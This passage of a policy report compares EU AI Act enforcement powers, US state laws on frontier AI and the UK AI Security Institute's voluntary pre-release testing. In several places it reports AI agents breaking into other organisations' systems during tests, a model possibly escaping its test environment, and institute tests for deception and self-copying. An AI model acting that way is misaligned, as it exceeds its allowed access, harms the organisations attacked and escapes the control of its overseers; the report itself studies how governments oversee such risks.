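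The next Congress looks fairly likely to codify the centre in statute and increase its funding. It looks unlikely to mandate a review that could hold back a release unless there is a worse incident or the president supports the idea. The most plausible condition for his support is preemption of state AI laws, because Trump and many Republicans want a single national rule. But the Democrats rejected broad preemption when they were in the minority, and they have less reason to accept it now that they control both chambers.

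## What European and US state laws require

The European Union can already demand access to an AI model even if the developer objects, a power that Congress has only debated. California, New York and Illinois have instead passed laws that require developers to publish safety policies or accept outside checks on them. None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model.

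### From a concern to a fine in the European Union

The EU's 2024 AI Act applies in every member state. It regulates general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and places heavier duties on developers of those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, loss of control and cyber offence among the risks.

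These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to investigate developers, demand changes and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

The main powers are in Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 of the Act. They could apply, for example, if a model on sale in Europe seemed to be helping people break into company networks and the Commission doubted that the developer had tested it properly.

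The Commission would probably start with a request for information under Article 91. It can ask for the technical documents the developer has to keep, and for anything else it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. The request must state its legal basis, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The AI Office can choose to talk to the company informally first.

If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of member-state representatives. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, regardless of what the documents contain. A panel of independent scientists can prompt such an evaluation by issuing a formal alert, which needs a simple majority of its members, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

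The developer then has to provide access. The Act mentions source code and APIs, the connections through which one program queries another. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds the model's weights, the computers that run it and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can set a deadline for providing access and a minimum connection speed. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would show what the testers were doing.

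These rules deal with most of the tactics a reluctant developer could use under a voluntary agreement. A developer that delivered late would miss a legal deadline, and one that provided a slow or restricted version would break the rule against constraints that "materially impede" an evaluation.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work, but it must consider whether they had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. This precaution is sensible, though it may rule out some of the best candidates, because private evaluation firms get much of their experience working for developers.

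If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can request safeguards under Article 93 of the Act. It can also ask the developer to restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. If the developer volunteers commitments during talks with the AI Office, the Commission can make them legally binding and end the case.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The limit would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €200 million. The Commission can also fine a developer for refusing access to a model, even if the model turns out to be harmless. The developer gets at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

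| | Testing agreements | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts a test | Developer offers a model | Commission can demand one |
| Who chooses the version and tools | Developer | Commission, within the purpose of the evaluation |
| Refusal of access | No penalty | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Response to a bad result | Developer decides | Commission can request safeguards, restriction or withdrawal |
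| Release before testing ends | Allowed | Generally allowed |

### The limits before release

The Act gives the Commission compulsory powers, but developers don't have to submit each new model or wait for approval. The Commission must find a reason to investigate, and the developer can keep selling the model in the meantime, so the burden of proof stays with the Commission.

The July rules give the Commission one power that comes closer to control over release. In an urgent case, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act.

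This power might not survive a legal challenge. The Commission adopted the rules under provisions that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fines. A developer could argue that an order to keep a product off the market is a new power that only the EU's legislature can grant. The Commission could reply that it may already request a restriction under Article 93, and that an urgent version of the same measure adds little. That reply is reasonable, but under Article 93 the Commission requests a measure and fines a developer that refuses, which is different from ordering the measure directly.

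The Commission's position is weakest before a model goes on the market. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development done before then, according to the copy kept by ETO, a technology research group at Georgetown University. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used before they go on the market, under an introductory passage of the Act reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu.

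This exemption matters for the summer's incidents, in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asked whether the Act covers a model that escapes its test environment. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that lawyers think the exemption puts testing outside the Act's reach.

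The Commission could point out that the exemption doesn't cover tests on a model that is already for sale or testing in real-world conditions. However, the Act defines real-world testing as something a developer sets up to gather data, so an accidental escape onto the internet doesn't clearly fit that definition.

A stronger argument is that some of a developer's duties begin before release. The European Commission's *Recital 114* states that developers should evaluate a model with systemic risk "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". Once the model is on sale, the Commission could demand the records of those evaluations and punish a developer that never ran them. It would have much more trouble demanding a model never offered to European customers. A developer could therefore avoid a compulsory evaluation, at least for a while, by launching in the United States first.

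### Whether the EU copied voluntary testing

The AI Act's drafters had very little voluntary testing to copy. Negotiators reached their compromise in December 2023. The Council, which represents the member states, endorsed a draft on 2 February 2024, and the European Parliament approved the Act in March by 523 votes to 46, according to the MIAI AI-Regulation Chair's *ToC of AI Act Final version* (2024). The first US testing agreements came in August 2024, five months after the vote.

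The British timeline is closer. Developers made their promises at Bletchley Park a month before the compromise, and UK AISI reported its first pre-deployment tests in the same month the Council endorsed the draft. Government testing was certainly being discussed, and some negotiators may have had it in mind. But the negotiators had no tested procedure to write into law and few results to learn from.

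The Act's enforcement powers look much more like older EU law. The Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, also lets the Commission demand information, accept binding commitments and impose fines based on turnover. This fits the prediction that a law unconnected to the testing agreements would take its wording from elsewhere. The EU had no voluntary testing programme of its own, so its experience mainly shows that a legislature can create a power to compel without one. It doesn't support the claim that voluntary testing replaces law, because there was no EU programme that could have reduced the pressure to legislate.

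### What the code of practice adds

The Act doesn't clearly require outside testing of a model. Recital 114 refers to "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate, so a developer may be able to do all the testing itself. A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and published in July 2025, is more demanding.

A company that signs the code's safety chapter must write a safety and security framework before it releases a model. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that the company must state in this framework what triggers an evaluation, how it will reduce risks and who is responsible. The company must then judge whether the risks are acceptable before continuing development or deployment. It also sends the AI Office a report on each model, normally by the time of release.

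The code also calls for signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model, unless the model is at least as safe as one the company has already assessed, or the company has searched properly and found nobody suitable. The code gives 20 working days as an example of adequate time for most evaluations, whereas the announced US agreements set no minimum. But the developer chooses the evaluators, and the code doesn't require it to choose a government institute.

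Soares reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does.

The Commission has started to treat outside evaluation as compulsory. Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, told Portuguese journalists in November that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have external experts test them (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). Her statement goes further than the recital, though it is easier to defend for companies that signed the code, since they agreed to outside evaluation as their way of showing compliance. Meta would have a better case for relying on internal tests, but it would have to persuade the Commission that they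 were good enough.

Even the signatories could disagree about the choice of evaluators. The AI Office held a workshop on what makes an evaluator qualified and independent, and published the results in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

The code's drafters worked between September 2024 and July 2025, after the first testing agreements and the first published government evaluations, so voluntary testing could more easily have influenced the code than the Act. The code's provisions on outside evaluators, testing time and access resemble what testers had been asking for, although private evaluation firms had been asking for much the same things as the government institutes.

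### The Commission's first four months

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information at the end of August. It asked some of the most advanced developers about the security of their models, their use of outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes a second set of requests, on copyright and training data, sent to more than 30 companies.

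OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to Euronews reporting that Constantin relays. This is a modest example of what legal authority adds, since the AI Office could attach a deadline and a possible fine to its next request, while a voluntary tester could only have asked again.

All the companies answered. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents. It asked how many there had been, which had affected Europe, which models were involved and how the companies had changed their practices, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also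 thought that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing, which a legal duty to report can't solve.

The Commission had not announced a compulsory evaluation or a fine by late November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter that urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. The signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, also wanted the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about computing use and test results.

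That capacity is limited. About 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety in 2026, according to Agence Europe. That is fewer than half the number of technical staff at UK AISI. The Commission is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). This suggests it wasn't ready to run its own evaluations of the most advanced models when its powers began.

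The scientific panel was late too. In July 2025 the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts during the year before it could enforce the rules (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*). It didn't appoint the panel's 60 members until June 2026 (European Commission, 2026, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*), so it could have relied on their alerts for only two of those twelve months.

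More access may not settle the most important disagreements. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that developers still largely decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. She proposes a public list of these choices, so that the AI Office could compare companies without telling them what to choose. She also mentions a Hungarian proposal to put EU safety teams inside the developers. The European Commission has shown some interest in this idea by inviting experts to a workshop on embedded evaluations (*Call for participants*).

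### Access to models before and after August 2026

There is no public sign that, by the time its powers began, the Commission had tested a frontier model before release. By May 2026 it had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos without getting access, while UK AISI had already tested the model. OpenAI had offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber on its own initiative. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* concluded that European regulators depended on companies volunteering.

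Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos in late May, but the two sides spent months negotiating the type and scope of that access. The American export order in June complicated the talks. ENISA had Mythos 5 by 10 September, though not the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The agency got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after its launch, according to Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*.

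Neither case appears to have been a compulsory evaluation. Clubic calls the Mythos handover an early application of Article 55 of the Act, but that article sets out developers' duties, and the power to demand access is in Article 92. A Commission spokesman credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. The Commission had said it would demand access where necessary, so its new powers may have made the company more willing to settle, but it didn't say whether they had.

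Britain got access earlier than the EU did, although it had no power to compel developers to provide it. This favours voluntary testing, because UK AISI had skilled staff and working relationships with the developers that the EU's legal powers could not immediately replace. However, the comparison is not a fair test of compulsion, because the Commission had held its powers for less than six weeks when its spokesman confirmed that ENISA had access. Britain's voluntary approach also had limits, since Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from both Britain and the EU.

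### California's SB 53

California's legislature first passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have prohibited developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. According to the California Assembly, it would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, though he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

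*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), from an expert group that Newsom had convened, then recommended a "trust but verify" approach. SB 53, which he signed that September, relies more on trust than on verification. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and states how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

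Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the office. If the incident creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company with $20 billion a year in revenue, while the EU's maximum fine is 3%.

SB 1047 would have gone further than SB 53 on nearly every point. FPF's *California’s SB 53* notes that the earlier bill required annual independent audits and incident reports within 72 hours. Its penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

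SB 53 doesn't let any public body test a model. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports, and the attorney general can sue over a false statement or a broken promise, but neither can demand the model. A developer that had never let an outsider test its models could comply with the reporting duty by reporting that fact.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says the approach lets government bodies verify companies' claims about risks. The statute allows only limited verification, because officials can compare a company's documents with its incident reports and whistleblowers' accounts but can't test whether a safeguard works. The report itself says California needs to strengthen its arrangements for evaluation.

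ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) similarly warns that without a robust requirement for outside verification, the state may be able to enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. Unless an employee comes forward, it is much harder to prove that a company skipped half of a promised biological test than to prove that its framework is missing.

### New York and Illinois

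New York's legislature also passed a bill in June 2025, the RAISE Act, that would have forbidden a developer to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating changes that removed this ban and brought the act close to SB 53.

The amended act takes effect in January 2027 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. They must publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers and publish annual reports, but its job is to supervise disclosure, not to test models. R Street, a free-market think tank, still considers the act excessive and included it in its "AI Terrible Ten" list of state AI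 measures.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further by adding an independent auditor to check whether a developer is following its own policies, and the bill passed nearly unanimously, according to Fortune (2026). Its sponsor, Democratic state senator Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed President Trump's threats against states that regulate AI.

An audit of this kind is narrower than a government test. If a company's policy promises to check every model for help with biological weapons, the auditor can ask for evidence that it did. The auditor doesn't necessarily repeat the check, and can't object that the policy should also have covered cyber-attacks.

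Two further California bills deal with verification. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, provided for state-approved private organisations to certify developers' precautions. AB 1405, as introduced the same year, would require auditors of AI systems to register with a state agency and meet independence standards. Both bills would have private firms carry out the examinations under state oversight, much as the FRONTIER Act would at the federal level.

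### Why publication hardened before access

SB 53 made it a legal requirement to publish safety frameworks, which developers had already started doing voluntarily. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023, and 16 companies promised to publish theirs at the Seoul summit in 2024. Anthropic then endorsed SB 53, which would bind its competitors too. The precursor claim predicts this pattern, in which a law copies a voluntary practice and a participant supports the law.

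The claim needs a qualification even here, because the law enforces a developer's promises but leaves much of their content to the developer. Suppose a company's framework says it will delay any model that fails a particular test. If the company releases such a model anyway, it breaks the law. If it first removes the promise, it must publish the new framework and its reasons within 30 days, but it can then release the model. The framework must cover certain subjects, such as how the company assesses catastrophic risk, but the law doesn't set the level of risk at which a company must stop.

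Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act requires a developer to give a model to the US centre or UK AISI. A developer may mention a test by either institute in its SB 53 report. It may also promise in its framework to allow such tests, and the state could then hold it to that promise.

Cost is probably part of the explanation. Officials can check a website to see whether a framework exists, and journalists, competitors and employees help them for free, but a testing institute needs secure computers and scarce specialists. A state could charge developers fees to cover the cost, but it would still have to compete with those developers for staff.

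Secrecy is another obstacle to compulsory testing by states. A published framework contains little that would help a spy, and SB 53 lets companies remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish. A compulsory test might require access to versions of a model without safeguards, which developers would resist giving to several states with different security standards.

National security supports the same conclusion, because some tests for weapons risks need classified information, which federal agencies control. A state could test for fraud or ordinary hacking without it, but legislators arguing for frontier AI laws cite other risks more often.

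Another reason is political and has little to do with testing. Outsiders can see when a company fails to publish a safety report, as British parliamentarians did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they can demand a law to prevent a repeat. When a company gives testers a weak version of a model, usually no one notices. A missing report is therefore more likely to lead to a law, even if the weak test version does more harm.

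The EU is the main counterexample. It gave itself compulsory access before it had many testers, secure computers or a scientific panel, so a lack of expertise doesn't prevent a legislature from creating the power, though it does affect how soon anyone can use it. The California and New York legislatures also passed bans on unreasonably risky releases, but the governors stopped them. The states therefore chose disclosure partly because of the two governors' caution and partly because testing is difficult in practice.

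Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services may also designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting that is at least roughly as strict as California's rules. A developer can then meet the state's reporting duty by declaring that it will follow the federal document. Because guidance documents qualify, one that is voluntary elsewhere could have legal effect in California. The US centre, which writes voluntary guidelines, could draft such a document. But the clause covers only incident reports, so passing a federal test would not excuse a developer from publishing its framework.

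## The United Kingdom's institute without a statute

Britain is the best available test of the claim that expertise leads to authority. UK AISI has far more money and staff than the US centre and has tested unreleased models since early 2024. Labour won the 2024 election promising to regulate the companies that build these models. As of early December 2026, the institute still had no statute and no power to require developers to submit models.

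### Money and position

The institute's budget is about £66 million a year. On 24 October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If it were spread evenly over three years, the annual budget would rise to about £106 million. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* puts the Budget's total funding for frontier testing, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils at £500 million. If the £120 million is part of that, the institute gets about a quarter of the total.

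UK AISI is also close to government decision-makers. Within days of becoming prime minister in July 2026, Andy Burnham moved the institute into a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, began attending Cabinet, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer reported that a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director in September 2025.

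None of this is secure, because a later prime minister could move the institute out again with another press release.

### Promises and delays

Leading developers promised pre-release testing of their models at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The promise had no legal force, so when some of them then withheld their models, publicity was about the only sanction available. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that the House of Commons science committee asked the next government to identify any developer that had refused.

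Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). The new government started drafting a bill. According to press reports cited in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, the bill would have made companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turned UK AISI into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day.

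This plan was close to what the precursor claim predicts, but it might not have secured much access, because a company can honour the Seoul commitments without giving any government a model.

The bill never appeared. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed it until at least the summer. In June it reported that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright. When Kyle left the post in September, the government had apparently not even published a consultation, according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy*. A witness said in evidence published by the UK Parliament that the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". A bill with that scope might have excluded the models UK AISI was testing.

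In January 2026 a member of the House of Lords complained that ministers had promised the regulation in the parliamentary session that was then ending, and that companies were "left in a state of flux" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

Pressure increased after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. The government's AI update three days later listed no frontier AI bill.

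On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel presented a bill to prohibit superintelligent AI. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers would not back this one but were "exploring" narrower measures on national security.

Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers. On 14 September the committee called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single statutory oversight body that could impose sanctions. It objected that British regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block dangerous ones, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

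Narayan sounded firmer in a speech on 12 October. He said the government would "legislate wherever necessary" and promised amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before the House of Lords. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, the amendments would cover loss of control and the reporting of serious incidents and near misses.

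But that bill mainly regulates essential services, such as energy, health and water, and the companies that supply their computing. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, found no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers in the speech. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, she warned that a reporting duty might apply only to an incident's victims. A hospital attacked by an AI agent would then have to report it, but the company that built the agent would not.

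The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the most detailed proposal in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. The report listed ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of statutory powers to access models and to stop dangerous development. It called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. A new regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training, prohibit a release or suspend a service, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

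Burnham responded to some of these concerns on 30 November, when he told senior MPs that AI might soon improve itself without human control. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI and promised to seek an international "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The only bill in the Downing Street statement is the one on cyber security. Burnham "asked" AI companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by UK AISI.

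Even if Parliament passes a law, the institute may not get the authority. The LabourList article proposed making it the regulator, but the business committee wants a separate one. Under the committee's plan, UK AISI would supply technical evidence, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, and the regulator would enforce the rules. The expert testers would then advise those who hold the power, as they would under the American AI Security Act, which would give compulsory reviews to the NSA.

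### Influence over fixes and authority over releases

UK AISI has considerable influence within government. In April 2026 ministers warned business leaders about AI-enabled cyber-attacks, relying largely on the institute's tests of Claude Mythos. The government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders* also gave UK AISI's estimate that frontier models' capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months before. A company could bring forward its security work in response, whether or not Anthropic agreed with the warning.

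The institute is also working with the National Cyber Security Centre and the government department responsible for digital policy, which have more formal roles, to develop ways to contain incidents involving AI agents. Transformer also reports that the institute's work feeds into regulatory regimes, so its findings could affect how a regulator uses its authority even though the institute has none of its own.

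On 29 November the institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. He read parts of the letter to MPs the next day, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Burnham had already planned to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency, so the letter probably added urgency to an existing policy.

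The institute has the most influence over developers when they can fix a problem with little effort. OpenAI and Anthropic both strengthened safeguards after the institute found weaknesses, and both have credited it with finding vulnerabilities in more recent models. Patching a jailbreak protects a developer's customers and reputation, and usually takes only some engineers' time.

Delaying a release costs a developer far more. Suppose UK AISI found, three days before a launch, that a model often attacked systems it had not been instructed to attack, and that correcting this would take two months of training. The developer could lose two months of sales and perhaps its lead over a competitor. The institute could explain the danger, the prime minister could telephone the chief executive, and the National Cyber Security Centre could warn British companies, but none of them could order the developer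 to wait.

Narayan advised developers in October that "if you can't adequately control the risks, do not release the system", but the developer judges what counts as adequate. A minister has told the Lords that the institute tests models against "clear red lines", including deception and the ability to copy themselves. Westminster Brief's *AI Superintelligence* reports that the institute had carried out more than 30 such tests in a couple of months. British law does not require a developer to do anything if its model crosses one of these lines.

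Informal influence is also hard for Parliament to examine. The business committee asked to meet UK AISI in July 2026 but got no confirmation for almost two months. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to the institute's director that the date it eventually proposed fell in a parliamentary recess. A statute could require regular reports to Parliament, though committees would probably still have to press for details.

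### Why Britain has no law

Ministers may have been satisfied with voluntary access. In June 2026 a minister boasted to the Lords that UK AISI was one of only a handful of organisations that had both Mythos and Fable before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In August Narayan called Britain's early access "really, really unique". ITPro's *UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns* reported that he told Reuters he would look at regulation to force testing if it became the right mechanism.

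This is good evidence for the substitution claim, because a minister pointed to voluntary access when asked about compulsion. It is not conclusive, since he left open the option of a law and was not opposing a particular bill.

The access he praised was interrupted within weeks. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until US authorities had reviewed them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official had confirmed the request when speaking to Bloomberg. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs the company had given no organisation outside the United States access to that model.

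By 12 October the institute was testing American models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In the speech announcing this, Narayan promised to legislate where necessary but did not propose a duty of access. Ministers had just seen the voluntary system fail, so satisfaction with it can't fully explain the lack of a law.

A second possible reason is fear that regulation would drive away models or investment. Narayan acknowledged in October that Britain depends on technology that foreign companies develop. The government's memorandums with OpenAI and Google DeepMind also combine safety work with broader plans for AI in the economy, so a dispute over testing could affect both. This circumstantial evidence shows why ministers might be cautious, but it does not show that a developer threatened to leave or that the government dropped the bill in response.

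The EU's experience is mixed evidence. Its cybersecurity agency got access to Mythos later than UK AISI did, but it did get access, after the Commission's enforcement powers began. Delay can also discourage investment, because companies deciding whether to expand in Britain don't know what rules they will face.

The evidence that ministers wanted to align with Washington is more direct. The Guardian reported in February 2025, citing Labour sources, that they had delayed the bill partly for this reason. The sources were anonymous, but they described the government's motives, which have to be inferred from most of the other evidence.

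Alignment with Washington is a less convincing explanation for late 2026. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) expected Burnham to struggle to balance domestic priorities with a tenser international environment. He has since been willing to disagree openly with Trump. Although Trump dismissed global AI regulation as a "globalist scheme" in September, Burnham made it the main goal of his G20 presidency, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). A compact may harm relations less than a British law that compels American companies, because Washington can decline to sign a compact.

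The government could probably have found parliamentary time for a short bill giving UK AISI a right of access if it had wanted one. It has a large Commons majority and found time for the cyber security bill. Lack of time is the most convenient explanation for a government to give for not legislating, though Parliament did have other demands on it. The LabourList article blamed "competing priorities", and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes that Parliament spent months on a dispute over AI and copyright during the passage of the Data (Use and Access) Bill.

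Three-quarters of the public supported giving the institute statutory regulatory powers, according to a YouGov poll reported by City AM, so public opposition was not the obstacle to a statute. The poll is weak evidence of pressure on ministers, because people can support a law without caring enough about it to change their vote.

### The case for a non-statutory institute

An institute benefits from having no statute because it can start work sooner and change its tests as risks change. UK AISI was testing unreleased models within months of its founding, while the EU legislated first and then waited until June 2026 for its scientific panel. UK AISI could also investigate whether models attack systems without permission as soon as that became a concern, whereas a narrowly written law might have confined it to weapons and ordinary hacking.

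Parliament could pass a statute that gives the institute a broad duty to evaluate serious risks and lets its staff choose the methods. The institute could go on testing by consent until the law took effect.

The argument from trust is stronger. De Zoete told MPs that UK AISI's "trusted relationships" let it test models that represent large advances, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Developers have shown the institute known weaknesses and switched off protections so that it could study the rest. A company might be less forthcoming with an agency that could fine it. Its lawyers might insist on handing over only what the statute listed, and the testers could have guaranteed access to a model but less help in understanding it.

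The White House's request interrupted access even though relations between UK AISI and the developers were good. A British law requiring access might not have prevented this either. If the US government had issued an export order instead of a request, an American company would have had to break either American or British law, and it would probably have obeyed its own government. Britain would have more leverage over Google DeepMind, which is based in London, and over any company that wanted to keep selling its models to British customers.

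The best argument against giving UK AISI enforcement powers is that they could damage its research. Its scientists might avoid uncertain methods or hesitate to publish a mistake if they had to defend their results in court. UK AISI has been able to report the setup error in its Zero Energy test and the misconduct of agents in its evaluations. In a dispute over a ban, the developer's lawyers would use such admissions against the institute.

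But this is an argument for separating the tester from the regulator, as the business committee proposes, and that separation does not require access to remain voluntary. Parliament could let the regulator demand access to a model and leave UK AISI to test it. Parliament would then have to decide how much the institute may tell the regulator. Developers will probably volunteer less if everything they disclose can become evidence against them, but if the institute cannot share its findings, the regulator may have to decide on a release without the best evidence available.
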